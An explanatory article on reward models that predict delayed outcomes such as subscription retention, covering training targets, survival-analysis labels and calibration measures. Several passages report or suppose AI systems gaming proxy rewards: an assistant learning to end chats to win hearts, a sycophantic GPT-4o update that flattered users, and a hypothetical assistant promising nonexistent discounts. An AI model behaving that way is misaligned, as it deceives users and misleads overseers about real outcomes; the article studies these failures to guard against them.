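# Reward models that predict long-run outcomes, and how they are checked before a policy is trained on them

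## What is a long-horizon reward model, and why check it before use?

A long-horizon reward model is a machine-learning model that uses a record of what a decision-making system did to predict how things will turn out much later. Developers then use that prediction as the reward when they train the system further. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to earn higher numerical rewards. Developers use these models when the outcome they care about arrives late. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, built one for a mental-health chatbot, where one outcome of interest was whether a user would return within a week. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, used a similar approach in marketing, predicting long-run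 revenue from subscribers to *The Boston Globe* to decide who should get a discount.

In each case the prediction stands in for an outcome that nobody has seen yet, so an error in the prediction becomes an error in what the system learns. That is why the model is first checked against cases whose outcomes are already known.

### The basic terms, in one example

A subscription service might let its customers ask an assistant built on a language model about bills, broken features and how to cancel. The one result the company cares about is whether each customer is still subscribed after 12 months.

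The *policy* is the rule or model that chooses actions. Here it is the assistant, which chooses each reply based on the conversation so far. A policy can also be much simpler, such as the rule at the *Globe* that uses a subscriber's characteristics to decide what discount, if any, to offer. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of situations, actions and results in one episode. One customer's trajectory runs from the first message to the assistant through every later conversation up to the 12-month mark.

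Each step $t$ of a trajectory carries a reward $r_t$, which may be zero. The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that point on, with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and small changes in it have a large effect over long horizons. A reward of 1 that arrives 100 replies from now adds 0.37 to the present return when $\gamma$ is 0.99, but only 0.006 when $\gamma$ is 0.95. The subscription example needs no discounting, so $\gamma$ is 1. The reward is 0 at every step until the last, where it is 1 if the customer is still subscribed and 0 if they have left, so the return is also 1 or 0.

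*Value* is the expected return from a given point if a stated policy $\pi$ acts from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

When the whole reward depends on whether a customer is still subscribed at 12 months, value is the probability of that outcome. In an invented example, an annoyed customer writes in about a double charge, and the probability is 0.70. It might rise to 0.78 once the assistant arranges a refund, or fall to 0.61 if the assistant sends a link to the help pages. Value is attractive as a training signal because the company can use these changes to credit or blame a single reply on the day the assistant writes it.

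The superscript $\pi$ shows that the value is for a particular policy. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the value of a state equals the average reward from the next step plus the (discounted) value of the state it leads to, so the value depends on everything the policy will do later. The same complaint about a double charge has a different value under an assistant that handles the follow-up well than under one that forgets the refund. A model trained on past trajectories learns values under the *behaviour policy*, the policy that produced those trajectories. For the subscription company, that policy is last year's assistant.

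### Why not wait for the outcome, or count thumbs-ups?

A long-horizon reward model lets a firm train a policy without waiting a year to see what happens. Yang and colleagues point out that a firm that waits learns nothing in the meantime and cannot update its policy until the results are in. They call an outcome long-term if it arrives after the next decision is due. For language models, the time between decisions is very short. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run at Meta of about 10,000 steps that took one to two days. Such training needs scores for replies the policy has just written, before anyone can observe their effects on customers a year later.

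Even when the late outcome arrives, it is weak evidence about any one action. A customer may cancel because of a price rise, a new job, or one bad conversation, but after perhaps a hundred replies the company learns only whether the customer cancelled. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a study of recommendations at Pinterest, describes data on return visits as sparse, delayed, and only partly attributable to any recommendation. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents, finds that a single reward at the end becomes less informative as the number of steps rises, and that researchers respond by creating signals for the steps in between.

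A thumbs-up is a tempting signal of that sort, since it comes within seconds and costs the company nothing. Han and colleagues compared users' reactions on their first day with whether the users were still active 8 to 14 days later. Users whose share of thumbs-ups was ten percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of staying, and for heart reactions the figure was 8%. So they trained a model to predict hearts and made its prediction part of the reward for a chat assistant. At the heaviest weighting they tried, hearts rose by 28% in a live test. But the share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.8%, and follow-up questions fell by about half. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the assistant had learned to end conversations. The live test measured hearts, so it doesn't show what happened to retention, but ending conversations early seems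 unlikely to keep users subscribed for a year.

Something similar happened at much larger scale in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to the GPT-4o model added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days, although its offline evaluations had generally looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the model. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

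People can also sincerely approve of an answer and then change their minds once they see its results. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), participants shopped with help from a chatbot trained on immediate ratings. They gave it an average of 3.74 out of 5 just after deciding what to buy. The average fell to 2.65 after the buyers learned whether the product met their requirements.

A thumbs-up is a *proxy reward*, a measurable reward that a policy is trained on in place of what its designers want. A long-horizon reward model's prediction is also a proxy, but it targets a later and more relevant event. Even the 12-month outcome is a proxy, because it counts a customer who could not find the cancel button as a success. Zhu and colleagues guard against this problem in their setting by combining predicted return visits with signs of whether the conversation is helping the user, such as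 the user reporting a new insight.

### How it differs from other reward models

Most reward models for language models predict human preferences. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard form, the Bradley–Terry model. People compare two replies, A and B, to the same prompt. The model gives each reply a score, $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the probability that a person prefers A is

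$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training raises the score of the preferred reply relative to the other. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A score of 3.2 has no meaning alone, and no later event could confirm or refute it. The model predicts someone's judgement on reading the replies, before the replies have had any consequences.

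A value function also predicts a later outcome, the return, but in ordinary reinforcement learning the reward itself comes from a separate source, such as a game score or a set of software tests. Developers train the value function alongside the policy on *on-policy data*, which are trajectories from the policy being trained. They subtract its prediction from the return the policy obtained to see whether an action did better or worse than expected. As training continues, new rewards keep correcting the value function's mistakes.

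A long-horizon reward model is a value prediction used as the reward, so the policy is trained to raise the prediction itself. In the subscription case, no true outcome will arrive during the training run to correct a mistaken prediction. After each assistant turn, for example, Zhu and colleagues' model predicts 39 aspects of the user's later behaviour, including whether the user returns within one, three or seven days. The assistant is trained to increase a weighted sum of these predictions.

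Some designs keep correcting the reward predictions against actual outcomes during training. In *Internalizing the Future* (2026), a language-model agent states its confidence at each step of a task. Training moves that confidence towards the return the agent later achieves, and also uses it as a reward for the step. The paper argues that tying confidence to actual returns reduces the risk of reward hacking, in which a policy does well on the proxy and badly on the real objective. This method suits tasks that finish in minutes or hours, but a subscription company would still have to wait 12 months for each correction.

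### The three steps

The procedure at the centre of this subject has three steps, which the company in the example would carry out as follows.

1. **Train on past trajectories.** The company gathers the records of customers whose 12 months are over. It fits a model to predict, from the conversations up to a given point, whether the customer was still subscribed at the end.
2. **Compare with realised outcomes.** The company has set some of those customers aside, and the model has seen none of their data. It now predicts their outcomes, and the company compares the predictions with what happened.
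3. **Optimise.** If the comparison is good enough, the company freezes the model. The assistant produces new conversations, with real or simulated customers, the model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The comparison in the second step checks both calibration and ranking. A model is calibrated if, among the customers to whom it gives a 70% chance of staying, about 70% stay. A model that gives every customer the company's average renewal rate is calibrated, but it can't help choose between replies because it scores them all the same.

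A model ranks well if it gives higher predictions to the cases that turn out better, even if the predicted values are inaccurate. Halving every prediction would ruin the calibration but would not change the ranking.

The work at *The Boston Globe* is good evidence that the whole procedure can succeed. Yang and colleagues used past data to link subscribers' early revenue and reading habits to long-term revenue, predicted long-term revenue for subscribers in an experiment, and derived a discount policy from the predictions. They then compared it with a policy derived from the true long-term outcomes and found no statistically detectable difference in performance. But the only choice in that first experiment was whether to cut a subscriber's weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks. The researchers had also assigned the discount at random, so their data included many examples of both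 actions the new policy could take.

### Old trajectories, new policy

For an assistant that writes free text, the company checks the reward model on conversations with last year's assistant, but training then produces an assistant that behaves differently. The reward model is therefore used on different trajectories from the ones it was checked on.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. They found this in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood-glucose regulation, and in the training of language models on human feedback. In every case the proxy correlated with the true reward before optimisation,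 and the correlation broke down afterwards. Their definition allows this because the two rewards may differ by any amount in situations that the base policy seldom reaches.

A held-out test can easily miss such situations. Suppose that in one conversation out of 10,000, last year's assistant promised a discount that did not exist. A test set of 5,000 conversations would have a 61% chance of containing no example. Suppose also that customers who hear about a discount sound pleased, and that the model has learned, correctly, that pleased customers tend to stay. Training could then lead the assistant to make the false promise in a third of its conversations, and the model would predict an excellent outcome for each, even though its test result was accurate for last year's assistant.

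A second problem comes from the definition of value and would remain even if every new conversation resembled the training data. The model learned to predict what follows a good first conversation *when last year's assistant handles the rest of the year*. If the new assistant is charming in the first conversation but careless with refunds in month five, the model's prediction after the first conversation will be too high.

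No choice of proxy removes the risk. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return never lowers the expected true return. They proved that, when every randomised policy is allowed, this holds only in trivial cases, such as a reward that never varies. How much trust a prediction deserves therefore depends on both the prediction and what the policy can do with it.

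Zhu and colleagues saw this when they used one reward model in two ways and tested both on simulated users. When they used it to pick the best of 64 candidate replies at each turn, predicted retention rose, and so did users' agreement and insight, both of which the reward favoured. When they trained the assistant directly against the same reward, predicted retention rose further, but agreement and insight fell, and the average reply grew from 116 words to 253 with little added content. Unlike picking among candidates, direct training was not limited to replies that the original assistants could already write.

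## How is a model trained on outcomes that arrive late?

To train a long-horizon reward model, a developer turns past trajectories into training examples. Each example pairs the history of a trajectory up to some point with a *target*, the number the model should predict at that point. A *loss* measures how far the prediction is from the target, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. When outcomes arrive late, the choice of target determines how long the developer must wait for each example and how noisy that example is.

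### The final outcome as the target

The simplest target is the return that the trajectory went on to obtain. Researchers call this a *Monte Carlo* target. For a customer who was still subscribed after 12 months, the target is 1 at every reply of the year, and for a customer who left it is 0 at every reply. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025), a method for training language models to reason, fits targets of this kind with a squared-error loss. For a trajectory of $n$ steps with final outcome $G$, the loss is

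$$L_{\text{MC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(V_\theta(s_t) - G\right)^2$$

where $V_\theta(s_t)$ is the model's prediction at step $t$.

A target of 0 or 1 may look wrong for a step whose true chance of success is 0.7. But the model sees many similar steps, about 70% of them with a target of 1, and the single prediction that makes the average squared error smallest is 0.7. The same holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification:

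$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\left[\,G\log V_\theta(s_t) + (1-G)\log\left(1-V_\theta(s_t)\right)\right]$$

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does. If the model predicts a 0.90 probability of success and the trajectory fails, the squared error is 0.81 and the cross-entropy is 2.3. If it predicts 0.99, the squared error rises only to 0.98, while the cross-entropy doubles to 4.6.

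In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model by classification on competition mathematics. They cut partial solutions at random points, had a small language model complete them, and labeled all the tokens in each completion alike, as correct, incorrect or unfinished. This produced 56 completions per problem and 2.5 million in all. When the value model guided the small model's search, average accuracy on four competition sets was 45.7%, compared with 39.7% for a majority vote over the same number of samples.

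The "unfinished" label is easy to overlook. *Seer* (2026), which trains a value model for research agents, leaves out runs that timed out or ended without an answer. If agents time out more often on hard questions, the remaining runs will make those questions look easier than they are. Wang and colleagues kept unfinished runs and counted them as failures, but they removed the roughly 10% of problems on which all 56 completions failed, which also makes problems look easier than they are.

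### The next prediction as the target

A *temporal-difference* target replaces the rest of the trajectory with the model's own prediction one step later:

$$L_{\text{TD}} = \left(V_\theta(s_t) - \left[\,r_t + \gamma V_{\bar\theta}(s_{t+1})\right]\right)^2$$

The bar over $\theta$ means that training holds the later prediction fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. A developer can compute this target as soon as the next step has happened, whereas a Monte Carlo target requires the whole episode (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

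Suppose a trajectory has three steps and ends in success, and the model currently predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. There is no discounting, and the only reward is a 1 at the end.

| Step | Current prediction | Monte Carlo target | Temporal-difference target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

At the first step, Monte Carlo training pulls the prediction from 0.5 towards 1, while temporal-difference training pulls it only towards 0.6. If the trajectory had failed at the end, the first Monte Carlo target would have been 0, but the first temporal-difference target would still have been 0.6. Under temporal-difference training, the final result changes the third prediction first, then the second and finally the first on later passes through the data.

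This makes the temporal-difference target much steadier. Suppose the true chance of success at step 1 is 0.55, and the next situation is equally likely to have a 0.6 or a 0.5 chance of success. The Monte Carlo target is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the model's later predictions are right, the temporal-difference target is 0.5 or 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Monte Carlo training would therefore need about 100 times as many trajectories to estimate the chance of success at step 1 with the same precision.

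The drawback of temporal-difference targets is that errors in the model's predictions bias them. If the model overrates both of the next situations by 0.1, the average target is 0.65 instead of 0.55, and correcting it requires better predictions at step 2, not more trajectories through step 1. The Monte Carlo average doesn't depend on these predictions, so it still approaches 0.55.

*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) shows why temporal-difference estimates can be more accurate than Monte Carlo estimates from the same data. A shop might, for example, test 100 designs for a web page, where few visitors click through to the checkout and few of those buy. A Monte Carlo estimate for each design uses only that design's few sales. A temporal-difference estimate multiplies the design's click rate by the sale rate at the checkout, which it can estimate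 from visitors to all 100 designs. In a simulated process of 120 steps, this pooling cut the mean squared error of the value estimates about fivefold. It cut the error for the difference in value between two starting points by up to a hundredfold, which matters because a policy learns from differences between actions.

In the same example, the method fails if one design misleads people into clicking. Its visitors will buy less often once they reach the checkout, so the pooled sale rate will be too high for that design. A model could avoid this by including the design each visitor saw in the state, but then visitors who saw different designs no longer share a state, and their data can't be pooled. Reward models for language-model agents usually lack shared states too, because their input is the whole transcript and the same transcript almost never occurs twice. Any pooling has to come from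 the network making similar predictions for similar transcripts.

Long horizons make the bias worse, because errors in each target carry over to the one before it. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an artificial task in which an agent must choose the right action at each of up to 4,096 consecutive positions. It compared training on the next prediction with training on the prediction 64 steps later. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version had much larger errors against the true values, and those errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and other learning rates helped little. A low temporal-difference loss is therefore poor evidence that predictions agree with outcomes.

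Developers can choose a target between the two extremes. In the example, a two-step target for the first step would be 0.8. A method called TD($\lambda$) takes a weighted average of the targets for all look-ahead lengths, with $\lambda = 0$ giving the one-step target and $\lambda = 1$ the Monte Carlo one. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first target is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.75$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as trading variance against bias. The best setting depends on how noisy the outcomes are and how much the developer trusts the later predictions.

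### Replaying from the middle

Developers can save and restore a coding agent's computer environment, so they can return to the middle of a trajectory, let the agent finish the task $N$ times, and count the $K$ runs that succeed. The share $K/N$ estimates the value at that point without relying on the model's own predictions, and it is less noisy than a single outcome. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) trains an agent's value model this way, with four continuations from each saved point and a squared-error loss.

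Four continuations still leave a lot of noise. If the true success rate is 0.6, the standard deviation of $K/N$ is 0.24 with four runs and 0.12 with sixteen. Some methods replace the share with a hard label, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines as 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. This label is a different quantity from value. With sixteen continuations, a position with a 5% chance of success would get a hard label of 1 more than half the time.

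Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, object to treating $K/N$ as if it were the true probability. Their model outputs a whole distribution over the success probability, a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the loss asks how likely that distribution made the observed count:

$$L = -\log\left[\binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha,\;N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\right]$$

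Here $B$ is the Beta function. A narrow distribution in the wrong place gets a large loss, while a wide one gets a moderate loss almost anywhere, so the model learns to predict a wider distribution when it is less certain. Li and colleagues used sixteen continuations per point, then had the model choose among sixteen solutions for each visual mathematics problem. Average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with standard training, depending on the underlying model. Their selection rule also penalised uncertain steps, so the new loss may not account for all of the gain.

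Replaying takes many attempts when success is rare. An agent that has to get 20 steps right, with an 80% chance at each, succeeds about once in 87 attempts, so most batches of sixteen would contain no success. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) proves that the computation needed for such estimates grows in proportion to one over the success probability, which shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The subscription company cannot replay a real customer's year at all. It could replay a simulated customer, but the labels would then describe the simulator.

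### Outcomes that have not happened yet

Suppose the company trains its model today. Of 1,000 customers who joined six months ago, 150 have already cancelled and another 150 will cancel before their first year ends. The company knows only the first 150 outcomes. If it drops the customers whose outcomes it doesn't know yet, the group's retention rate appears to be zero. If it counts those customers as successes, the rate appears to be 85%, but the eventual figure will be 70%. Advertisers wait for a purchase instead of a cancellation, so they make the opposite mistake and record a click as a failure when the purchase comes after the data was collected. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) calls such a click a "fake negative".

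The company could remove the skew by leaving out everyone who joined in the past year, but the newest customers in the data would then have joined 12 months ago, when the company used an older assistant and may have charged different prices. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a choice between labels that are fresh but incomplete and labels that are complete but stale.

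They avoid much of the dilemma with a technique from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. Applied to the subscription company, it splits the year into four quarters. For each quarter $b$ the model predicts a *hazard* $h_b$, the probability that a customer who is still subscribed when the quarter begins will cancel before it ends. The chance of staying all year is then

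$$P(\text{stay}) = \prod_{b=1}^{4}(1-h_b)$$

With hazards of 10%, 8%, 8% and 8%, this comes to $0.90 \times 0.92^3 \approx 0.70$. The loss for each quarter is cross-entropy, restricted to the customers who can provide evidence about it:

$$L_b = -\frac{1}{\sum_i m_{ib}r_{ib}}\sum_i m_{ib}\,r_{ib}\left[\,y_{ib}\log h_{ib} + (1-y_{ib})\log(1-h_{ib})\right]$$

The label $y_{ib}$ is 1 if customer $i$ cancelled in quarter $b$. The *maturity mask* $m_{ib}$ is 1 once the outcome for that quarter is known, and the *risk indicator* $r_{ib}$ is 1 if the customer was still subscribed when the quarter began. A customer who joined seven months ago and is still subscribed supplies two examples, "did not cancel" for each of the first two quarters, and none for the rest of the year. A customer who left in month two supplies one example, a cancellation in the first quarter.

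The mask can bring back a small version of the original skew. Tejera Vicente and colleagues count an event as soon as it happens, even if its period is still running, but count people without an event only once the period ends. For the subscription company, that rule would count a cancellation in month seven at once but leave out customers of the same age who stayed. Waiting for the quarter to end in both cases would remove this skew.

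On advertising data, the model matched an established method that reweights examples to allow for missing purchases. It beat the best of the simpler models trained only on complete labels by up to 81% on one measure of accuracy. Those simpler models also had a different architecture, so the handling of delay explains only part of that gap. The fourth-quarter hazard can still be estimated only from customers who joined at least a year ago, so the method adds recent evidence about early cancellations but not about late ones.

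Temporal-difference targets offer another way to use unfinished trajectories. In *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency*, Vargas Vieyra and Frossard (2024) fill in the unobserved part of a sequence with the model's own prediction from the next state. They name customer churn as one application. For the customer in month seven, the current prediction would help set the targets for the earlier months. The predictions come from a copy of the model that changes slowly, because targets that shift with every update can make training unstable. The approach beat standard methods on datasets with long sequences. As is usual in temporal-difference training, errors in a prediction carry over to the targets derived from it, so if the prediction at month seven still reflects last year's prices, the targets for the earlier months will too.

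Whichever target the model is trained on, its training data contains no evidence about a change that came after the last recorded outcome. If the company raised its prices in the spring, last year's labels don't show how customers respond to the new prices at renewal. The company can shorten the period it trains on, but then it has fewer examples, and the longest outcomes still take a year to arrive.

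### The label belongs to the policy that finished the trajectory

The value a model learns is that of the policy that finished each trajectory, even if another policy began it. A perfectly trained version of Wang and colleagues' classifier would output the expected reward when one fixed model, with 1.5 billion parameters, completes the solution. Some of the partial solutions came from a model with 32 billion parameters. If one of these opens with a clever idea that the small model cannot carry through, it gets a low value. *SCAN* (2025), which studies labels made by repeated completion, likewise attributes most wrong labels to the limits of the completing model.

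A value model trained for one policy can still help guide another. Wang and colleagues also used their value model to guide larger models. The gain over majority voting was 6.0 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 5.9 for the 7-billion model and 1.4 for the 14-billion model. They drew fewer samples from the larger models, so the mismatch between policies may not be the only reason the gain shrank.

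There is also a theoretical reason to expect that an old policy's values can improve a new one. It uses the *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. The *policy improvement theorem*, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets it out, concerns a new policy $\pi'$:

$$\text{if } Q^\pi(s,\pi'(s)) \ge V^\pi(s) \text{ for every } s, \text{ then } V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^\pi(s) \text{ for every } s$$

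In the earlier double-charge example, a new assistant satisfies the condition if it always arranges the refund (0.78 against 0.70) and otherwise behaves as before. The theorem holds because the new policy can replace the old one a step at a time. If the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest, the result is, by assumption, no worse than using the old policy throughout. Letting the new policy choose the next action as well is again no worse, and repeating this to the end of the trajectory replaces the old policy completely.

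So the company needs exact action values for the old assistant, but it does not need to know the new assistant's values in advance. Errors matter because a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions that the model overrates. For example, the old assistant rarely promises a discount that does not exist. If the true chance that a customer stays after this promise is 0.50 but the model estimates 0.90, the new policy will make the promise every time, and retention among customers with a double charge will fall from 0.70 to 0.50.

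*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that when the action values are only estimates, the new policy improves on the old one only if its apparent gain is larger than a penalty for error. The penalty depends on how much the model's average error over the new policy's actions exceeds its average error over the old policy's actions. Held-out trajectories from the old policy measure only the error over the old policy's actions. The guarantee also covers only one round of improvement, because the next round requires the new assistant's action values and a frozen reward model still gives the old assistant's.

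### Recent models trained on delayed outcomes

Recent work on forecasting shows that a language model can learn from outcomes that arrive late. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added about 100,000 generated ones. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and showed the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned in text and gave a probability $\hat p$. Once the outcome $y$ was known, the model received a reward of $-(\hat p - y)^2$, the negative of the *Brier score*. This is the squared-error loss with a Monte Carlo target, negated for use as a reward. The expected reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability.

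They trained the model on each question only once, in date order, because a second pass taught it the answers. Every test forecast was dated after the last training question had resolved. Testing on all resolved questions would have skewed the sample towards yes, because a question such as "Will this happen before June?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. They therefore limited the test set to questions whose scheduled closing date had already passed. The subscription company could likewise select customers by when their outcome was due, whether or not it came early.

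In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model and 5,120 generated questions about news events, with horizons from days to several weeks. The forecasting model saw only articles published before a cutoff date. A separate, frozen language model read later articles and decided what had happened, without seeing the forecast. The reward was the log score, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed.

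The table compares the models before and after training. Lower is better in both columns, and a constant forecast of 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25.

| Test questions | Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| | 14B model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| | Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
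| 293 from Metaculus | 32B model before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| | 32B model after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

The trained 14B model also did better than OpenAI's much larger o1, which scored 0.202, although the 14B figure combines seven forecasts per question. The trained 32B model beat an untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211 on the Metaculus questions. The evidence from *Future-as-Label* is a little weaker on timing because the paper separates training from test questions by forecast date, so some training outcomes may have arrived after the test period began. *Future-as-Label* also discards events that the resolving model could not settle with confidence, and those may be harder than average to predict.

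Calibration depended heavily on the details of training. One common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and divides their rewards by the spread within the group. When Turtel and colleagues used it without safeguards, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 8% were that extreme. Dividing by the spread had shrunk the large penalties for confident mistakes, which train a forecaster to be cautious.

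Both studies show that training on realised outcomes can make predictions more accurate. Neither tests what happens when a policy is trained on those predictions, because a forecast about an election does not change who wins, whereas an assistant's reply affects whether the customer stays.

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents whose actions do affect the result. The agents search a large collection of documents, making up to 60 tool calls before they answer. A program can check the answer, but only at the end, and standard GRPO gives every action in the run the same credit. TRACE adds a reward for each tool call, based on the change in an estimated value from one step to the next. In the three-step example, the predictions 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and the final success would give credits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. These add up to 0.5, the difference between the first prediction and the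 outcome. The total doesn't depend on the number of steps, so an agent can't raise it by adding useless searches.

TRACE does not train a value model to get these estimates. The developers already know the correct answer to each training question, so they ask how probable a frozen copy of the starting model finds that answer after each tool call. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

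$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that cuts $d$ from 0.2 to 0.1 gets a reward of 0.69, while one that cuts it from 5.1 to 5.0 gets only 0.02. The full method also looks three calls ahead, since a search may not help until the agent opens a result. This lookahead loses the exact sum but gives better credit to early actions. The training signal includes the final-answer reward throughout.

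On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed set of documents, a 4-billion-parameter agent scored 7.2% before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 35.6% after TRACE. A 30-billion-parameter agent scored 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6%. Most of the improvement came from training on the final outcome alone, as GRPO does, and TRACE's step-by-step credit added about six points. With the longest look-ahead tested, however, the smaller agent scored 28.9%, below plain GRPO. These comparisons rest on single training runs, so small differences between settings mean little.

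TRACE suits questions with a short answer that someone already knows. Tao and colleagues doubt that the probability of one reference answer would measure progress on a code change that spans several files, because many solutions could pass the tests. The subscription company has no reference answer, so it would have to learn its value estimates from the records of past customers.

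## When are its predictions calibrated, and how is that measured?

For a held-out customer, let $f(X)$ be the model's prediction from the trajectory so far, $X$, and let $Y$ be the realised outcome. The model is calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y \mid f(X)\,\right] = f(X)$$

The left side is the average outcome among all cases with the same prediction, which for renewals is the share of customers who stay. The equation constrains only this average, so a model can be calibrated even if it predicts 0.7 for an even mix of customers whose true chances of staying are 0.95 and 0.45.

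The same equation applies to returns measured in money. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) develops a theory of calibration for real-valued outcomes, in which a predicted average must equal the average outcome among the cases given that prediction. To check this, a company can sort customers by predicted revenue, split them into tenths and compare predicted with actual revenue in each tenth. *Mobile Gamer Lifetime Value Prediction via Objective Decomposition and Reconstruction* (2025) does this with players' payments.

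Revenue predictions are harder to check than renewal predictions, because a few customers often account for most of the revenue. Suppose one customer in 100 pays 8,000 dollars and the rest pay nothing. The true average is 80 dollars, but the average of a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 25 dollars, so we could not reliably distinguish a correct prediction of 80 from a wrong one of 60. *CC-OR-Net* (2026), a model of customers' lifetime value, makes accuracy on rare high spenders a separate goal, alongside correct ranking and accurate amounts.

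### A small average error and a large one at the top

Suppose the company tests its renewal model on 1,000 held-out trajectories, and the model gives only three different predictions.

| Prediction | Trajectories | Realised rate | Prediction minus realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| 0.3 | 500 | 0.32 | −0.02 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the realised rate against the prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, but here the point for the top group lies well below it. Models seldom give two cases the same prediction, so developers sort similar predictions into bins, often ten or fifteen, and plot each bin's realised rate against its average prediction.

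Expected calibration error summarises the diagram in one number. With $n_b$ of the $N$ cases in bin $b$, an average prediction $\bar f_b$ and a realised rate $\bar y_b$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar f_b - \bar y_b\right| = 0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.065$$

This ECE looks respectable beside the 0.062 that Turtel and colleagues' trained forecaster had on Polymarket questions, but half its weight falls on the bottom group, where the model is nearly right. A policy trained on these predictions will be pushed towards the top group, where the model is off by 0.20. If training moved 80% of trajectories into the top group and 15% into the middle one, ECE would rise to 0.17 even if each group kept its realised rate, which it might not do under a new policy. The reward would also exaggerate progress, because moving a trajectory from the bottom group to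 the top adds 0.60 to the prediction but only 0.38 to the true chance of renewal.

Other summaries of the same table put more weight on the top group. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports an average that counts every bin equally, which would be 0.09 here. It also reports a "Positive Brier" score, which squares the overestimates and ignores the underestimates. Overestimates are more worrying in a reward model because training pushes the policy toward whatever the model overestimates.

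### Noise, cancellation and repeated predictions

Chance accounts for part of any gap. With 200 trajectories, a realised rate of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.03, so the gap in the top group is about six standard errors and almost certainly real. The gap is less than two standard errors in the middle group and about one in the bottom group.

ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance differences never cancel out. A perfectly calibrated model tested on three groups of these sizes would still have an ECE of about 0.02 on average. With 100 bins of ten trajectories each and predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, its ECE would be about 0.1. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) also finds that binned ECE can be large for a perfectly calibrated model.

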